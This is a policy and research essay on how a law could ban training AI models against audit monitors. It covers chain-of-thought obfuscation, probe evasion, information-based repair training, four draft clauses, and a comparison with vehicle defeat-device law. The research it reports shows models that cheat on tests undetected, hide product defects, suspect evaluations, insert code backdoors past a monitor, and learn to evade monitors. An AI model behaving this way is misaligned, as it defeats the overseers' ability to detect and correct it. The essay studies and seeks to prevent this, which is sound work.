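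OpenAI said it was confident that architecture changes had not caused the shift, which it found to correlate with Astra's ability to work without written reasoning. Its researchers also denied putting any direct pressure on the chain of thought. Pachocki gave a broader explanation in his essay *An Alien Mind*. Better pretraining has made models more capable without written reasoning, and they have become better at reasoning about their own reasoning. Models also mix reasoning with messages to people, tools and other AI systems. Developers have to supervise many of those messages, which blurs the boundary between them and the reasoning that OpenAI wants to leave alone.

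The blurred boundary is a form of output pressure, so OpenAI's denial of direct pressure doesn't rule out indirect pressure. The correlation with no-CoT capability doesn't rule out a contribution from architecture either, since the November study found that some architectural changes increase that capability. Pachocki's figure for computational depth suggests that this contribution was limited in Astra, but outsiders can't confirm that without rerunning part of the training with a different architecture.

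If OpenAI's account is complete, its training of Astra broke none of the clauses on losses, rewards, samples or selection. A developer could obey the whole prohibition and still release a model that its auditors can barely monitor.

### Applying the tests

| Route | Does a verdict enter? | Can the developer log the decision? | Is there a measurable difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repair of flagged environments | Yes, through engineers | Yes | Unknown; OpenAI reported no evidence of one |
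| User ratings beside summaries | No | Yes | Testable by hiding the summaries |
| Training on answers alone | Only if a monitor scores the answers | Yes, but the log covers most of training | None in Google's comparison of two runs |
| Length penalties | No | Yes | Likely, from evidence on length and compression |
| Model-written data | Possibly, several models earlier | Only with records of each model's teachers | Yes, in controllability |
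| Pretraining and architecture | No | Yes | Yes, in no-CoT capability |

Environment repair is the only route here that clearly passes both the verdict and record tests, and developers should be free to use it. Most routes with better evidence of a measurable difference involve no verdict. A broad ban on "indirect optimization pressure" would therefore most heavily restrict work that has little to do with training against a monitor.

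The prohibition should apply only when a monitor has produced a verdict and someone has used it in an identifiable decision. Requiring a verdict separates the prohibited conduct from ordinary training, and requiring a decision gives inspectors something to look for and lets engineers know what to avoid. If a developer reads a monitor's report and has a better idea a year later, the verdict has probably influenced a model, but no log could record that influence.

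A breach shouldn't require a measurable difference. If it did, a developer who put an audit monitor in the reward could escape the rule by reporting that nothing changed. Small experiments can also miss the loss of rare admissions, as in OpenAI's accidental grading. The difference test is more useful for deciding which ordinary decisions should be checked for effects on monitorability. On present evidence, these include length penalties, new architectures and large amounts of model-written data.

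One objection is that a developer could use the permitted routes deliberately, for example by adding a length penalty because it expects the model to stop recording its motives. If audit results guided that choice, the restriction on selection applies. If they did not, the developer's intent would be difficult to prove, and the same penalty would do the same damage if a developer added it only to save money. Measuring the result covers both developers without a dispute about intent.

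### Where a duty to report should take over

Korbak and colleagues advise weighing monitorability. A law could make this advice concrete by requiring developers to test monitorability before and after each listed decision and send the results to the inspector. For a length penalty or an architectural change, the developer could train two small models that differ only in that respect, as Google could compare a run with visible thoughts to one without. The final model would still need its own test, because effects in small models may not carry over to large ones.

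Industry groups and researchers have already proposed much of the reporting. The Frontier Model Forum recommends that developers publish monitorability evaluations, run standard versions once they exist and include the results in model cards. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* proposes four indicators: how natural the reasoning is, how faithfully it reflects the model's actual process, how much misbehaviour a monitor detects, and how much better monitoring works with the reasoning than without it. An audit of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind found that none of them discloses all four.

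Such reporting is possible even for older models. OpenAI has added results from its full suite to the system cards of four earlier models, from o3 to GPT-5.4 Thinking, and partial results for o1. Some of the tests use private or restricted data, so an outside inspector would need access to that data to repeat all of them.

The score also depends on which model serves as the monitor. Exame describes a simulated security test by the UK AI Security Institute in which GPT-6.2 Astra monitored GPT-6 Astra. The monitor missed 19% of the violations when it saw only the actions, and 51% when it also received the full reasoning. OpenAI's system card doesn't explain the rise or give the number of records. The institute warned that models from the same family may share blind spots. It also said that OpenAI had temporarily asked it to process the full reasoning only with OpenAI's own models, which made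 the evaluations less effective and harder to compare.

A reporting duty should therefore require a company to name the monitor, show results with and without the reasoning, and let the inspector use another company's model. It should also require a sample of real use, because the reasoning a model writes when it suspects a test may be a poor guide to what it writes at other times. In a different OpenAI study that Exame reports, six models wrote that they suspected an evaluation in 57% to 83.7% of attempts on one test, and in 4.6% to 23.5% of episodes from real coding work.

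Reporting alone would not stop the decline, because a company could publish worse results with every release and carry on. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed around the start of October 2026 want a stronger commitment that would address this. In a joint letter that Understanding AI quotes, they argue that as long as companies rely on monitorability for safety, they "should not move forward with developments that further decrease monitorability". Taken literally, this could rule out almost any better base model, given the link between perplexity and no-CoT capability.

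OpenAI's commitment falls between the two. In the Astra system card, it said it would not accept further degradation beyond a limit "without new ways to demonstrate alignment generalization", but it didn't specify the limit. A reporting duty would provide the measurements needed to set such a limit, as well as the industry-wide limits Pachocki has proposed. Regulators could begin collecting these measurements before anyone agrees on the limits.

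Developers may also be able to repair some of the damage. Bakker and Anwar tested a further stage of training that rewards reasoning for being informative about the model's own answer. The measure is mutual information,

I(C; A | x) = H(A | x) − H(A | x, C)

where H is the uncertainty about the answer A to a task x, before and after someone reads the reasoning C. If a model refuses a request half the time and complies half the time, the uncertainty is one bit. Reasoning that always reveals which will happen carries that whole bit, and stock phrases that appear in both cases carry none.

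Monitorability improved in all three models that the researchers had chosen because their reasoning was degraded, including one that had learned to evade a monitor. The method needs no monitor and no labels for misbehaviour. It doesn't guarantee that the reasoning will reveal a model's motives, because reasoning can predict an answer perfectly without explaining why the model gives it.

The reward in this method depends on the reasoning, so a strict ban on exposing reasoning to the reward would forbid the method. Such a ban would need an exception for training that rewards reasoning only for predicting the answer, whether the answer is good or bad.

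## Which monitors, and which direction of pressure, the ban covers

A ban on using an audit monitor's verdict in a loss, a reward or a selection is of little use unless it defines which monitors it covers. Suppose an inspector has a probe that scores activations for deception, and a developer wants to penalise deception during training with its own probe. Whether that penalty is lawful depends on which monitors the ban covers besides the inspector's probe.

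### How far the protection could reach

The narrowest clause would protect only the auditor's exact monitor, meaning a probe with the same coefficients or a CoT monitor with the same language model and prompt. A developer could then reword the CoT monitor's prompt and train against that version without violating the ban.

Extending the clause to copies and retrained versions closes that gap. The clause would then cover a probe that the developer refits to the inspector's examples, a small model that imitates the inspector's CoT monitor, and the inspector's prompt run on a newer model. An inspector can check for these in the developer's records because each comes from the audit monitor. But a developer could still build a deception probe from public data, perhaps the same data the inspector used.

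A clause that covered every monitor for the same property would cover that probe, but it would also prohibit ordinary honesty training. As *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* describes it, the reinforcement-learning stage of Anthropic's Constitutional AI uses a language model's ratings of answers for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness as the reward. If the inspector audits for honesty, the model that produces those ratings is a monitor for the same property.

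The widest clause would bar any monitor that reads a given signal, either the activations or the CoT, from influencing training. For activations, this would forbid feature rewards and every other use of a probe in training. It wouldn't fully isolate the CoT, because training on outputs alone can spill over into the reasoning, as *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* also found.

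| What the clause protects | What a developer could still train on | What it would forbid needlessly |
|---|---|---|
| The exact monitor | The same monitor with a new prompt | Almost nothing |
| Copies and retrained versions | An independent probe fitted to the same public data | Little |
| Any monitor for the same property | A monitor for a neighbouring property, such as flattery | Ordinary honesty training |
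| Any monitor of the same signal | Judges that read only the answer | Most training uses of probes |

### What makes two monitors similar

Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster and former OpenAI researcher, would extend the protection beyond copies. In a comment on *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, he sees no strong principled reason to train on behaviour but not on the CoT. His red line is that developers must have some test of what the model is really thinking that they don't train on, and that "you don't train on anything remotely similar to it either". He thinks the CoT is the best candidate for this test, but would prefer to have several such tests.

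A drafter who adopts this line has to define "remotely similar". The inspector needs to know whether two monitors fail together, and comparing how they are built doesn't help much. Wehner and Fritz's ten toxicity probes had the same purpose and came from the same dataset, yet their coefficient vectors pointed in fairly different directions.

Two monitors might share blind spots. Suppose each catches 90% of misbehaviour. If their misses are independent, 1% gets past both. If the second monitor misses 80% of what the first one misses, 8% gets past both. If training against the first monitor removes everything it can catch and leaves the rest, the second catches 90% of what remains when misses are independent, but only 20% when they overlap this much.

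The monitors' accuracy doesn't reveal which case applies. A regulator could cap the correlation between their misses, which is 0 in the first case and 0.78 in the second. But measuring that correlation requires labelled examples of misbehaviour, and people are least likely to have labels for misbehaviour that both monitors miss.

Monitors can also degrade together even if they shared no blind spots before training. One CoT monitor might look for suspicious motives and another for gaps in the argument. If training leads the model to write less, both have less text to check. Comparing the monitors' blind spots on the original model would not predict this.

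A reader of the same post proposed an experiment that would. Researchers would take several methods of detecting misalignment on the AuditingBench benchmark and train a model against one of them. They would then measure how much less the model misbehaves and how much worse the other methods become at detecting the remaining misbehaviour. Doing this for each of ten methods would take ten training runs and give 90 comparisons. The results needn't be symmetrical, since training against a CoT monitor might ruin a probe even if training against the probe left the CoT monitor intact.

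Nobody appears to have published the full experiment, but existing results cover parts of it. When Wong and colleagues penalised models using one judge, three other judges lost about 70–80% as much accuracy as that judge did. In Wehner and Fritz's toxicity study, adding one probe to the loss lowered the AUC of held-out probes by about a third as much as it lowered that probe's AUC, though this result comes from single noisy runs. The tasks and measures differ too much for these figures to show that judges are generally more alike than probes.

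*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* summarises a more encouraging experiment by Anthropic. Researchers trained Claude Sonnet 3.7 to insert subtle backdoors (hidden security flaws) into code. One monitor saw only the code, and the other also saw the model's reasoning. When training used only one monitor, the model learned to use its reasoning to get past it. When training used both, the model could not use its reasoning to insert more backdoors successfully without alerting the monitor that read that reasoning. The post also takes the experiment as a sign that an output monitor can remain useful after training against a CoT monitor alone. If so, monitors that read different things may be dissimilar enough that developers could train against one and audit with the other.

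A broad definition of similarity could rule out useful training. The post argues that a model may not learn to reason well in high-stakes situations if developers never train it on anything close to them, and that some correlation between training and evaluation is acceptable in exchange for removing more bad behaviour. A commenter replies, as one did to Nanda, that developers need a detector they haven't trained on. This tradeoff is hard to assess without the proposed experiment, because nobody knows how much a given degree of similarity reduces reliability.

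### Reserving probes and reserving CoT monitors

Some researchers argue that developers have more freedom to train against probes than against CoT monitors, because an inspector can fit new probes to other data or layers, while all CoT monitors depend on the same text. They add that people read the CoT directly but can't read raw activations, so training against a probe doesn't spoil a signal that human auditors were already using.

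The dependence on one text has a mathematical form. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, compare the best possible CoT monitor with the best monitor that sees only the task. Let x be the task, C the reasoning, and Y the property that the inspector cares about, such as whether the answer cheats. Reading the reasoning can raise accuracy by at most

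√(2 I(Y; C | x))

where I(Y; C | x) is the mutual information between the reasoning and Y, given the task. If training reduces it to 0.005 nats, no CoT monitor can gain more than 10 percentage points of accuracy from the reasoning, however capable the monitor is.

Real monitors do worse than the best possible one for two reasons. A monitor may misread what the reasoning implies about the answer, which Anwar and colleagues call the information gap. Or it may predict the answer correctly but misjudge whether the answer counts as misbehaviour, which they call elicitation error. A reserved CoT monitor can help with both, so it's worth having when training has exploited one judge's weaknesses, but it can't recover information that the model no longer writes down.

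The case for probes also has weaknesses. A probe penalty in the reward changes which texts the model produces, so it can also change what a CoT monitor reads. Human readers could fairly easily spot the evasive text that researchers have seen so far, but that may not hold for more capable models.

Reserved probes can also fail together. If an inspector had held ten general deception probes in reserve, all ten might have failed after the ordinary reinforcement learning that Taufeeque and colleagues studied. Using probes of different designs may help more than adding more probes. Gupta and Jenner found that probes that score each token separately were vulnerable to evasion, but probes that take the highest score in a passage, or learn which tokens to attend to, remained robust.

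These differences support separate scopes for the two signals. For the CoT, there is good reason to ban training on any monitor that reads it, because training on one can damage the CoT for all the others. For activations, the ban could cover the audit probe and similar probes, while allowing developers to train on probes that differ in data, layer and design.

### The dilemma of a secret monitor

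An inspector could avoid much of the argument about copies by keeping the audit monitor secret. A developer that has never seen the monitor can't knowingly put it in a reward or use it to rank checkpoints.

But that developer also can't tell whether its own monitor closely resembles the inspector's. Suppose each fits a deception probe to the same public dataset, and the developer trains against its own. If the law forbids training against similar monitors, the developer has broken it without being able to know. If the law forbids only knowing use, the developer has complied, but the inspector's probe may have lost accuracy without either side noticing. Redwood Research, in its criticism of Anthropic, warns that developers can accidentally put pressure on many properties they meant to hold out of training, and that their evaluations can then radically mislead them.

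Publishing the monitor creates a different risk. Haskins and colleagues fine-tuned a customer-support model on synthetic documents, first to teach it to conceal product defects. Later documents described a CoT monitor and the threat of shutdown if it detected the concealment. The documents contained no examples of obscured reasoning, and no monitor scored the model. Bakker and Anwar, who reproduced the experiment, report that the model kept denying defects while its reasoning became less revealing. A public description of a real audit monitor could also enter a model's training data, though the effect would probably be weaker, since the researchers wrote their documents for this purpose and had already taught the model to conceal defects.

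The inspector could instead disclose what the audit monitor protects but keep its details secret. The developer would declare every monitor it trains on, including the data, layer or prompt behind each one, and the inspector would choose an audit monitor unlike any of them. The inspector would be responsible for making sure the audit monitor differs from the training monitors, which is sensible because only the inspector can see both. The developer would have a definite duty to declare its monitors truthfully and train on no others.

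The inspector could reject a declared monitor as too close to the secret one. Each rejection would reveal a little about the secret monitor, so a developer that submitted hundreds of variants could learn roughly what it detects. Limiting submissions would reduce this risk. The arrangement is harder to run when the secret monitor belongs to the company's own safety team, because the team then has to keep it secret from colleagues who train the model.

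### Training that makes reasoning more informative

So far the pressure has favoured models that set off fewer alarms. Training can also do the opposite and make misbehaviour easier for monitors to find.

Anwar and colleagues designed the reward for informative reasoning that Bakker and Anwar later used to repair degraded models. The model writes n attempts at the same task, with reasoning c₁ to cₙ. For an attempt with reasoning c and answer a, the reward is

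(1/|a|) [ln π(a | x, c) − ln((1/n) Σₖ π(a | x, cₖ))]

where |a| is the answer's length and π(a | x, c) is the probability of the answer given the task and the reasoning. Suppose there are four attempts. The answer has a probability of 0.8 after its own reasoning and 0.1 after each of the other three. The average is 0.275, so the bracket is ln(0.8/0.275), or about 1.07. If the answer were equally likely after all four, the bracket would be zero, because the reasoning would reveal nothing about which answer was coming.

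Anwar and colleagues tested this reward on 7-billion-parameter models in three tasks that each had a loophole. In Python problems, the reward depended on two visible tests, while a hidden third test checked for a general solution. In hard maths problems, the grader accepted any negative number. In the third task, the model translated theorems into Lean, a formal language for proofs, and the reward depended only on the syntax. The monitor was another 7-billion-parameter model that read the task and the reasoning.

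In the maths and Lean tasks, the monitor's accuracy fell sharply even when the reward depended only on the task. Rewarding the model for passing the monitor made detection worse in all three tasks. In the Python task, cheating declined for about 400 steps and then returned, mostly undetected.

When the researchers added the information reward and left the monitor's verdict in place, the model stopped cheating on Python and never started on maths. On Lean it cheated less but didn't stop, and the monitor's accuracy held up less well than in the other two tasks. For comparison, the researchers used correct labels to reward the model whenever the monitor's verdict was right. Without any labels, the information reward led to nearly the same monitor accuracy on Python and maths.

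Bakker and Anwar used the information reward in their repair stage without a monitor or a task reward. They capped the reward for reasoning that was already informative, so that training concentrated on the least informative attempts. They also penalised the model for changing which answers it gave after a given piece of reasoning, because it could otherwise earn the reward by giving ordinary sentences private meanings.

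One test started from a model that had learned to cheat on Python problems without being caught. The last column of the table is calculated from the averages in the other columns.

| Training stage | Attempts that cheat | Problems truly solved | Cheats caught | False alarms | Cheats among attempts that pass the monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 86.3% | 11.2% | 1.4% | 2.9% | 86% |
| Information reward alone | 10.7% | 20.7% | 54.5% | 20.1% | 6% |
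| With the penalty on changed meanings | 26.6% | 48.6% | 37.4% | 3.9% | 19% |

With the penalty, the model cheated far less and solved many more problems. But the monitor still missed 63% of the remaining cheats, so the chance of cheating was 27% overall and still 19% when the monitor gave a pass. This is a modest improvement on the original model, for which a pass did not lower the chance of cheating at all.

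Most of the gain in problems solved came from changes in the model's reasoning. The original model solved 47.6% of the problems when the researchers gave it the new reasoning and let it write the code, compared with 12.0% when it used its own reasoning. It could turn good reasoning into correct code but rarely produced such reasoning itself.

On the customer-support model, the same method cut denials of defects from 55.6% to 24.5% of the relevant cases, and the monitor's recall on the remaining denials rose from 39.5% to 93.1%. On a model whose reasoning had been compressed to save tokens, the method recovered 56% of the lost monitorability on one set of science questions while preserving 80% of the savings, but it recovered only 24% on competition maths.

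The method also helped models with no induced fault. On three safety benchmarks, two CoT monitors and a probe predicted more accurately whether the model would give an unsafe answer. Their balanced accuracy (the average of accuracy on safe and unsafe answers) rose by about 3 to 11 percentage points. This result is also relevant to similarity, because it shows that monitors of different signals can improve together when the reasoning changes.

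The theory covers only properties of the answer, not properties of the model such as whether it suspects it is being tested. Models can also inflate the measure. Anwar and colleagues told a larger model that the evaluator rewarded reasoning that made the answer predictable. The share of reasoning that repeated the answer at least twice then rose from 3.8% to 55%, but the estimated information rose only slightly, and a judge found deliberate gaming in about 1% of attempts.

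The method also did not reverse every effect of compression. Compression had raised length-adjusted CoT controllability from 3.2% to 6.1%, and it remained at 6–7% after the new training. Researchers had deliberately damaged all the degraded models, and Bakker and Anwar leave open whether the gains would survive later training or renewed pressure from a monitor.

### Whether the direction should matter

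A clause forbidding all training on the monitored signal would be easy to state, but it would outlaw both this repair method and deliberative alignment, in which OpenAI fine-tunes a model on reasoning that refers to its safety rules. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* describes such fine-tuning as probably harmless. A commenter with access to versions of OpenAI's o3 from before its safety training reports that the reasoning in those versions contained less of the odd, repetitive wording found later, but accepts that this doesn't show that such fine-tuning necessarily makes reasoning less legible.

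A ban on only the training that lowers a monitor's alarms would rely on a poor guide to the direction of pressure, because the number of alarms also falls when a model improves and rises when a monitor starts to work. In the Python repair, the figures imply that the monitor flagged about 1.6% of attempts before training and 13% afterwards, although cheating had fallen by more than two-thirds. In the customer-support test, the monitor correctly flagged about 22 denials per 100 relevant cases before training and 23 afterwards, although the model denied defects less than half as often.

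Other measures can also mislead. In the maths task, rewarding the model for passing the monitor raised the coverage of its reasoning from 2.1 to 3.3 on a four-point scale, while the monitor became less accurate. A developer judged on coverage could have claimed that training against the monitor made the model easier to monitor. Recall on known misbehaviour is a better measure, but it requires tasks where somebody knows whether the model misbehaved. The evaluation suite in *Monitoring Monitorability* could supply some of these tasks, and an inspector would need to add private ones.

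The same practice can also make reasoning more monitorable in one setting and less monitorable in another. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) found that ordinary reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers can make reasoning more monitorable without any special reward. The gain was negligible on excessively hard tasks, and training with longer contexts could reduce it. Ordinary reinforcement learning made reasoning less monitorable in the maths task with the loophole, where all the problems were from the hardest group.

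*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* quotes an abstract by Kaufmann and colleagues at Google DeepMind, who try to predict the direction of the pressure before training starts. They split the reward into a term for the answer and a term for the reasoning. The terms conflict if reasoning that earns one reward makes the other harder to earn. For example, a penalty for mentioning a cheat conflicts with a task reward that the cheat would earn. They predict that conflicting terms reduce monitorability, unrelated terms don't affect it, and aligned terms improve it. Their experiments confirmed that conflicting terms reduce it. But to classify a reward this way, a developer has to know whether cheating would earn reward in the task, and developers discover many loopholes only after a model has found them.

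An inspector can more easily check how the reward uses the monitor. The code shows whether an attempt gets a higher reward when the monitor doesn't flag it, and whether the reward uses a monitor at all. The second check distinguishes Bakker and Anwar's method from the earlier version that kept the monitor's verdict in the reward.

The ban should cover training a model on the audit monitor's output even when the aim is to make the model easier to monitor. A developer could reward a model whenever the audit monitor judged it correctly, but Bakker and Anwar note that such feedback has produced limited or monitor-specific improvements. The model might become easier for that one monitor to read on the training tasks, and the inspector would then overestimate how well monitoring works elsewhere.

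An exemption makes more sense for training on the signal without a monitor, as in the repair method. The developer would have to show the improvement on tasks with known misbehaviour, using monitors it had kept out of training, and report recall and false alarms separately. Without the false-alarm rate, the information reward alone would look like the better repair in the Python test, even though its monitor wrongly flagged one in five honest or failed attempts.

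## Four ways to word the prohibition

A ban must define both which monitors it protects and what developers may not do with them. A drafter can name forbidden practices, restrict where a monitor's verdicts may be sent, limit how much those verdicts influence training, or prohibit training that makes the monitor worse.

### The sample clauses

These four clauses are illustrations and do not come from any law or proposal. Their numbers are placeholders. In each clause, "audit monitor" includes copies and retrained versions.

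> *List (illustration).* A developer shall not put an audit monitor's score in a loss or a reward, choose training samples by its verdicts, or use those verdicts to rank checkpoints, hyperparameters or training recipes.

> *Information flow (illustration).* No verdict of an audit monitor, and nothing derived from one, may enter a process that changes or selects a model's weights.

> *Amount (illustration).* In any one training effort, an audit monitor's verdicts may convey no more than 20 bits to training and selection, and graders may read the model's reasoning in no more than 0.1% of graded episodes.

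> *Effect (illustration).* A developer shall not carry out training that lowers an audit monitor's recall on known misbehaviour by more than five percentage points at the same false-alarm rate.

The amount clause counts bits by the number of answers the monitor could have given. A pass/fail verdict counts as one bit, so a developer who filters training data by these verdicts reaches the 20-bit limit after 20 samples. Picking the best of four responses counts as two bits, so best-of-4 training reaches the limit after ten prompts.

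An audit monitor supplies the score or verdict in every case in the table except accidental grading and training on outputs alone, where ordinary graders score the model.

| Case | List | Information flow | Amount | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe term in the loss | Forbids | Forbids | Forbids | Depends on recall |
| Monitor score in the reward | Forbids | Forbids | Forbids | Depends on recall |
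| Accidental CoT grading | Permits | Permits | Forbids above 0.1% of episodes | Depends on recall |
| Filtered training data | Forbids | Forbids | Forbids | Depends on recall |
| Training on best-of-n samples | Forbids | Forbids | Forbids | Depends on recall |
| Rejection sampling only in deployment | Permits | Permits | Permits | Permits |
| Choosing among 20 checkpoints | Forbids | Forbids | Permits | Permits |
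| Retraining after a failed audit | Permits | Forbids | Depends on how much the audit reveals | Depends on recall |
| Repairing flagged environments | Permits | Forbids | Depends on the number of repairs | Depends on recall |
| Training on outputs alone | Permits | Permits | Permits | Depends on recall |

### Where the clauses disagree

The effect clause differs from the other three on every practice that feeds a monitor's score directly into training. Under it, a developer learns only after training whether the training was lawful. It would have prohibited the training that taught OpenAI's coding agent to evade its monitor, but allowed the HACKTRACE penalty because the monitor stayed accurate. It would allow filtering if the monitor's misses were random but not if they were systematic.

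For a probe, whether the clause permits the training can also depend on the words "at the same false-alarm rate". In the earlier example, a penalty lowered the deceptive answer's score to 0.1 and the honest one's to 0.001, and the probe missed the deception at its old cutoff. If the inspector lowers the cutoff to 0.05, the probe separates the two answers as well as before, so the clause permits the training. That is reasonable only if the inspector has labelled examples from the trained model to use in resetting the cutoff.

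The list and the information-flow clause don't cover accidental grading, because ordinary graders don't give audit verdicts. The amount clause would have covered the exposure in GPT-5.4 Thinking but not the smaller error in Claude Opus 4.6. The effect clause would probably have allowed the exposure in GPT-5.4 Thinking, since OpenAI's tests found no loss of monitorability. It would probably have left the Mythos Preview case in dispute.

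Choosing among 20 checkpoints conveys at most 4.3 bits, well within the amount limit. The effect clause also permits it, because choosing a checkpoint isn't training. A drafter could add "or selection" to that clause, but would then have to specify which of the 20 checkpoints provides the baseline for recall.

The disagreement over failed audits and flagged environments matters most in practice, because developers need to respond to both. The information-flow clause forbids both responses, since the verdict prompts a change to the weights. The list permits both, as long as the developer doesn't compare several remedies by their audit scores. Under the amount clause, a bare "fail" uses one bit, but a one-page explanation can use thousands.

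The limit also permits some repairs and forbids similar ones, a distinction that no safety argument supports. Suppose a developer has 1,000 training environments and the monitor lists the two it flagged most often. There are 499,500 possible pairs, so the list conveys 18.9 bits and the developer may repair both environments. If the monitor lists three, there are about 166 million possible sets, so the list conveys 27.3 bits and the developer may not act on it.

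The effect clause is the only one a developer could breach by training on outputs alone. This could happen if the developer's audit relied on a general deception probe like those that failed in the experiments by Taufeeque and colleagues, even if the developer never ran a monitor during training.

### Evasion, overreach and records

A developer can get around the list of banned methods by using one it doesn't name, such as editing a probe's direction out of the weights. The list would need to be amended regularly as researchers invent new methods. It forbids little harmless work, but it stops a developer from filtering training data with its most accurate monitor. An inspector would look for breaches by searching the training code for the monitor's score and tracing each training sample back to whatever filter kept it.

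The information-flow clause makes it harder for a developer to evade the ban with a new method, but easier to evade it by giving a false reason for a change. If an audit monitor flags an environment, the developer can run its own monitors on that environment until one also flags it, then record that flag as the reason for the repair. An inspector could compare the log of who opened each audit report with the history of changes to code and data. A repair made an hour after an engineer read about the fault would look suspicious, but one made three months later would prove nothing.

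Read literally, the clause also forbids nearly every useful response to an audit. Bowman's colleagues couldn't have restored their missing dataset. Even a developer that rejected a model and released an earlier checkpoint instead would be in breach, because it would have chosen the weights based on the verdict.

Under the amount clause, a developer could split one training effort into ten and claim 20 bits for each, or keep the share of exposed episodes at 0.1% and train for longer. The clause could also prohibit harmless work, namely the third repair and any audit report detailed enough to be useful. An inspector could detect a breach by counting queries, provided that only the inspector can run the monitor.

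The effect clause lets developers choose the test. They could measure recall on crude misbehaviour that any monitor would catch. They could also split training into ten stages that each lower recall by four points, so that it falls from 95% to 55% without breaching the clause.

It can also penalise real improvement. Suppose 200 of 1,000 models misbehave and the monitor catches 180 of them. A developer finds the cause of the more obvious misbehaviour and fixes it without using the monitor. The monitor now catches 30 bad models and misses the same 20 as before. Misbehaviour has fallen by three-quarters, yet recall has dropped from 90% to 60%. A limit on the number of undetected cases would avoid this result, but an inspector would still need to know about cases that the monitor missed.

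To prove a breach, an inspector needs saved checkpoints from before and after training, and many labelled examples. The inspector would need about 680 known cases of misbehaviour from each checkpoint to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in recall from 90% to 85% with an ordinary significance test, far more than are likely to exist for serious deception.

Whichever wording legislators choose, someone outside the company has to be able to examine its records. Delaney and colleagues recommend that governments set up the means of verification while policies on monitorability are still only a possibility.

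### How vehicle law defines a defeat device

Vehicle regulators have long dealt with products that perform better in tests than in use. Before a manufacturer can sell a new type of car in the EU, an approval authority must confirm that it meets emission limits. A defeat device is a part that makes the car's emission controls less effective in ordinary driving.

The EU defines a defeat device in Article 3(10) of *Regulation (EC) No 715/2007* (2007), and the US defines it in section 86.1803-01 of the Code of Federal Regulations, *Definitions*. ICCT (2016), a research organisation that studies transport emissions, points out that the two definitions use nearly identical language but arrange it differently. The US text first defines an "auxiliary emission control device", which senses driving conditions and adjusts the emission controls, and then sets out when such a device is a defeat device.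 The EU text does both in one definition.

| | EU | US |
|---|---|---|
| What it is | Any element of design | Any element of design, including software, calibrations and "the results of systems interaction" |
| What it does | Senses temperature, speed or any other parameter in order to adjust or switch off part of the emission controls | The same |
| What results | The controls work less well in conditions that drivers can reasonably expect in normal use | The same |
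| Exception for damage | Needed to protect the engine against damage or accident and for safe operation of the vehicle | Needed to protect the vehicle against damage or accident |
| Exception for starting | Does no more than engine starting requires | The same |
| Exception for tested conditions | The emission tests substantially include the conditions | The driving cycles or fuel-economy tests substantially include the conditions |
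| Exception for emergencies | None | Emergency vehicles that might otherwise lose power |

The definitions don't require an intent to deceive. The purpose they mention is adjusting the emission controls, and an engineer can establish that purpose by examining the software.

The US text puts the exceptions in the definition of a defeat device, so a device that qualifies for one isn't a defeat device. Under the EU regulation, such a device is still a defeat device, but Article 5(2) exempts it from the ban.

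Case C-693/18 showed how much can depend on an exception. It arose from French criminal proceedings against a manufacturer whose diesel engines sent some exhaust gas back through a valve to reduce nitrogen oxide emissions. Software recognised the conditions of the approval test and opened the valve wider than in normal driving. An expert report found that the narrower opening helped keep the engine from ageing and clogging, so the French court asked whether the exception for protecting the engine applied.

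The Court of Justice ruled on 17 December 2020 that the exception did not cover ageing and clogging. The law firm Sidley summarises the reasoning in *European Court of Justice Ruling on Defeat Devices in Diesel Vehicles* (2021). The Court interpreted the exception strictly because it was an exception to a prohibition, and limited it to sudden and exceptional damage, where an immediate risk creates a specific hazard while someone is driving. If ageing and clogging had qualified, manufacturers could have installed defeat devices just to reduce wear, and the ban would have lost its effect.

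The Court also rejected a narrow reading of the definition. It held that software counts as an element of design, and that a device that improves emission control during the approval test is a defeat device even if it sometimes does the same on the road. The Court of Justice of the European Union gave the same answers in three related cases in *CLCV and Others (Defeat device on diesel engines II)* (2021).

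A later case, *GSMB Invest* (2022), concerned a Volkswagen whose updated software kept its exhaust treatment fully effective only between 15 and 33 °C and below 1,000 metres. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that the software was a defeat device, because Europeans often drive in colder weather and at higher altitudes. The court also added three limits to the exception. The device must be necessary both to protect the engine and for safe driving. It counts as necessary only if no other technical solution, even a more expensive one, was available at the time of approval. A device that operates for most of the year can't qualify, because the exception would then apply more often than the ban.

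Manufacturers had expected a looser reading. According to Sidley, they routinely rely on engine protection when they certify diesel vehicles in the US, where regulators accept that soot deposits can cause malfunctions. Similar wording thus produced a broad exception in the US and a narrow one in the other jurisdiction.

The same could happen to an exception that let AI developers act on an audit verdict "where necessary for safety". A developer can give a safety reason for almost any change to training, so a broad reading would leave little of the ban. But the Court's test of need would be too strict for AI. It would forbid a developer from repairing a fault found by an audit if its own monitors could have found it, leaving a known fault in training. The rule that an exception mustn't apply more often than the ban itself suits AI better. If a developer releases most of its models after several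 rounds of failed audits and retraining, the exception has replaced the ban.

### Where the comparison fails

Engineers design a defeat device, so an inspector can find them and the software they wrote to recognise the test. But a trained model may behave differently under a monitor even though nobody designed it to, so a ban that applied only to elements of design would not have covered what OpenAI's coding agent learned.

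The US phrase "the results of systems interaction" comes closest to covering a property that emerges from training. But the device must still sense something for the purpose of adjusting the controls, and it is unclear whose purpose that would be in a trained model.

The successor to the 2007 regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2024/1257* (2024), known as Euro 7, removes this difficulty. It bans "manipulation devices" and "manipulation strategies" and defines both mainly by their result, which is that the vehicle appears to comply when tested but doesn't comply when driven outside the test. The definitions don't mention sensing or purpose, and the article containing the ban lists no exceptions. Approval authorities have had to apply the regulation to new types of cars and vans since 29 November 2026.

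An older definition of tampering, in an article headed *Definitions* on the UK's legislation website, is also based on effect. It covers changes to a vehicle's emission controls or propulsion system that worsen its emissions, "whether intended or not".

A similar definition could cover a model that behaves well only under a monitor, whatever the cause. It would be much harder to enforce than the rule for cars, because an AI inspector who wants to know what a model does outside the audit usually has to rely on another monitor, which training may also have made unreliable. Regulators can measure a car's emissions on the road with instruments that don't depend on the car's software. The Code of Federal Regulations allows the US regulator to test heavy vehicles under normal driving conditions if it suspects a defeat device.

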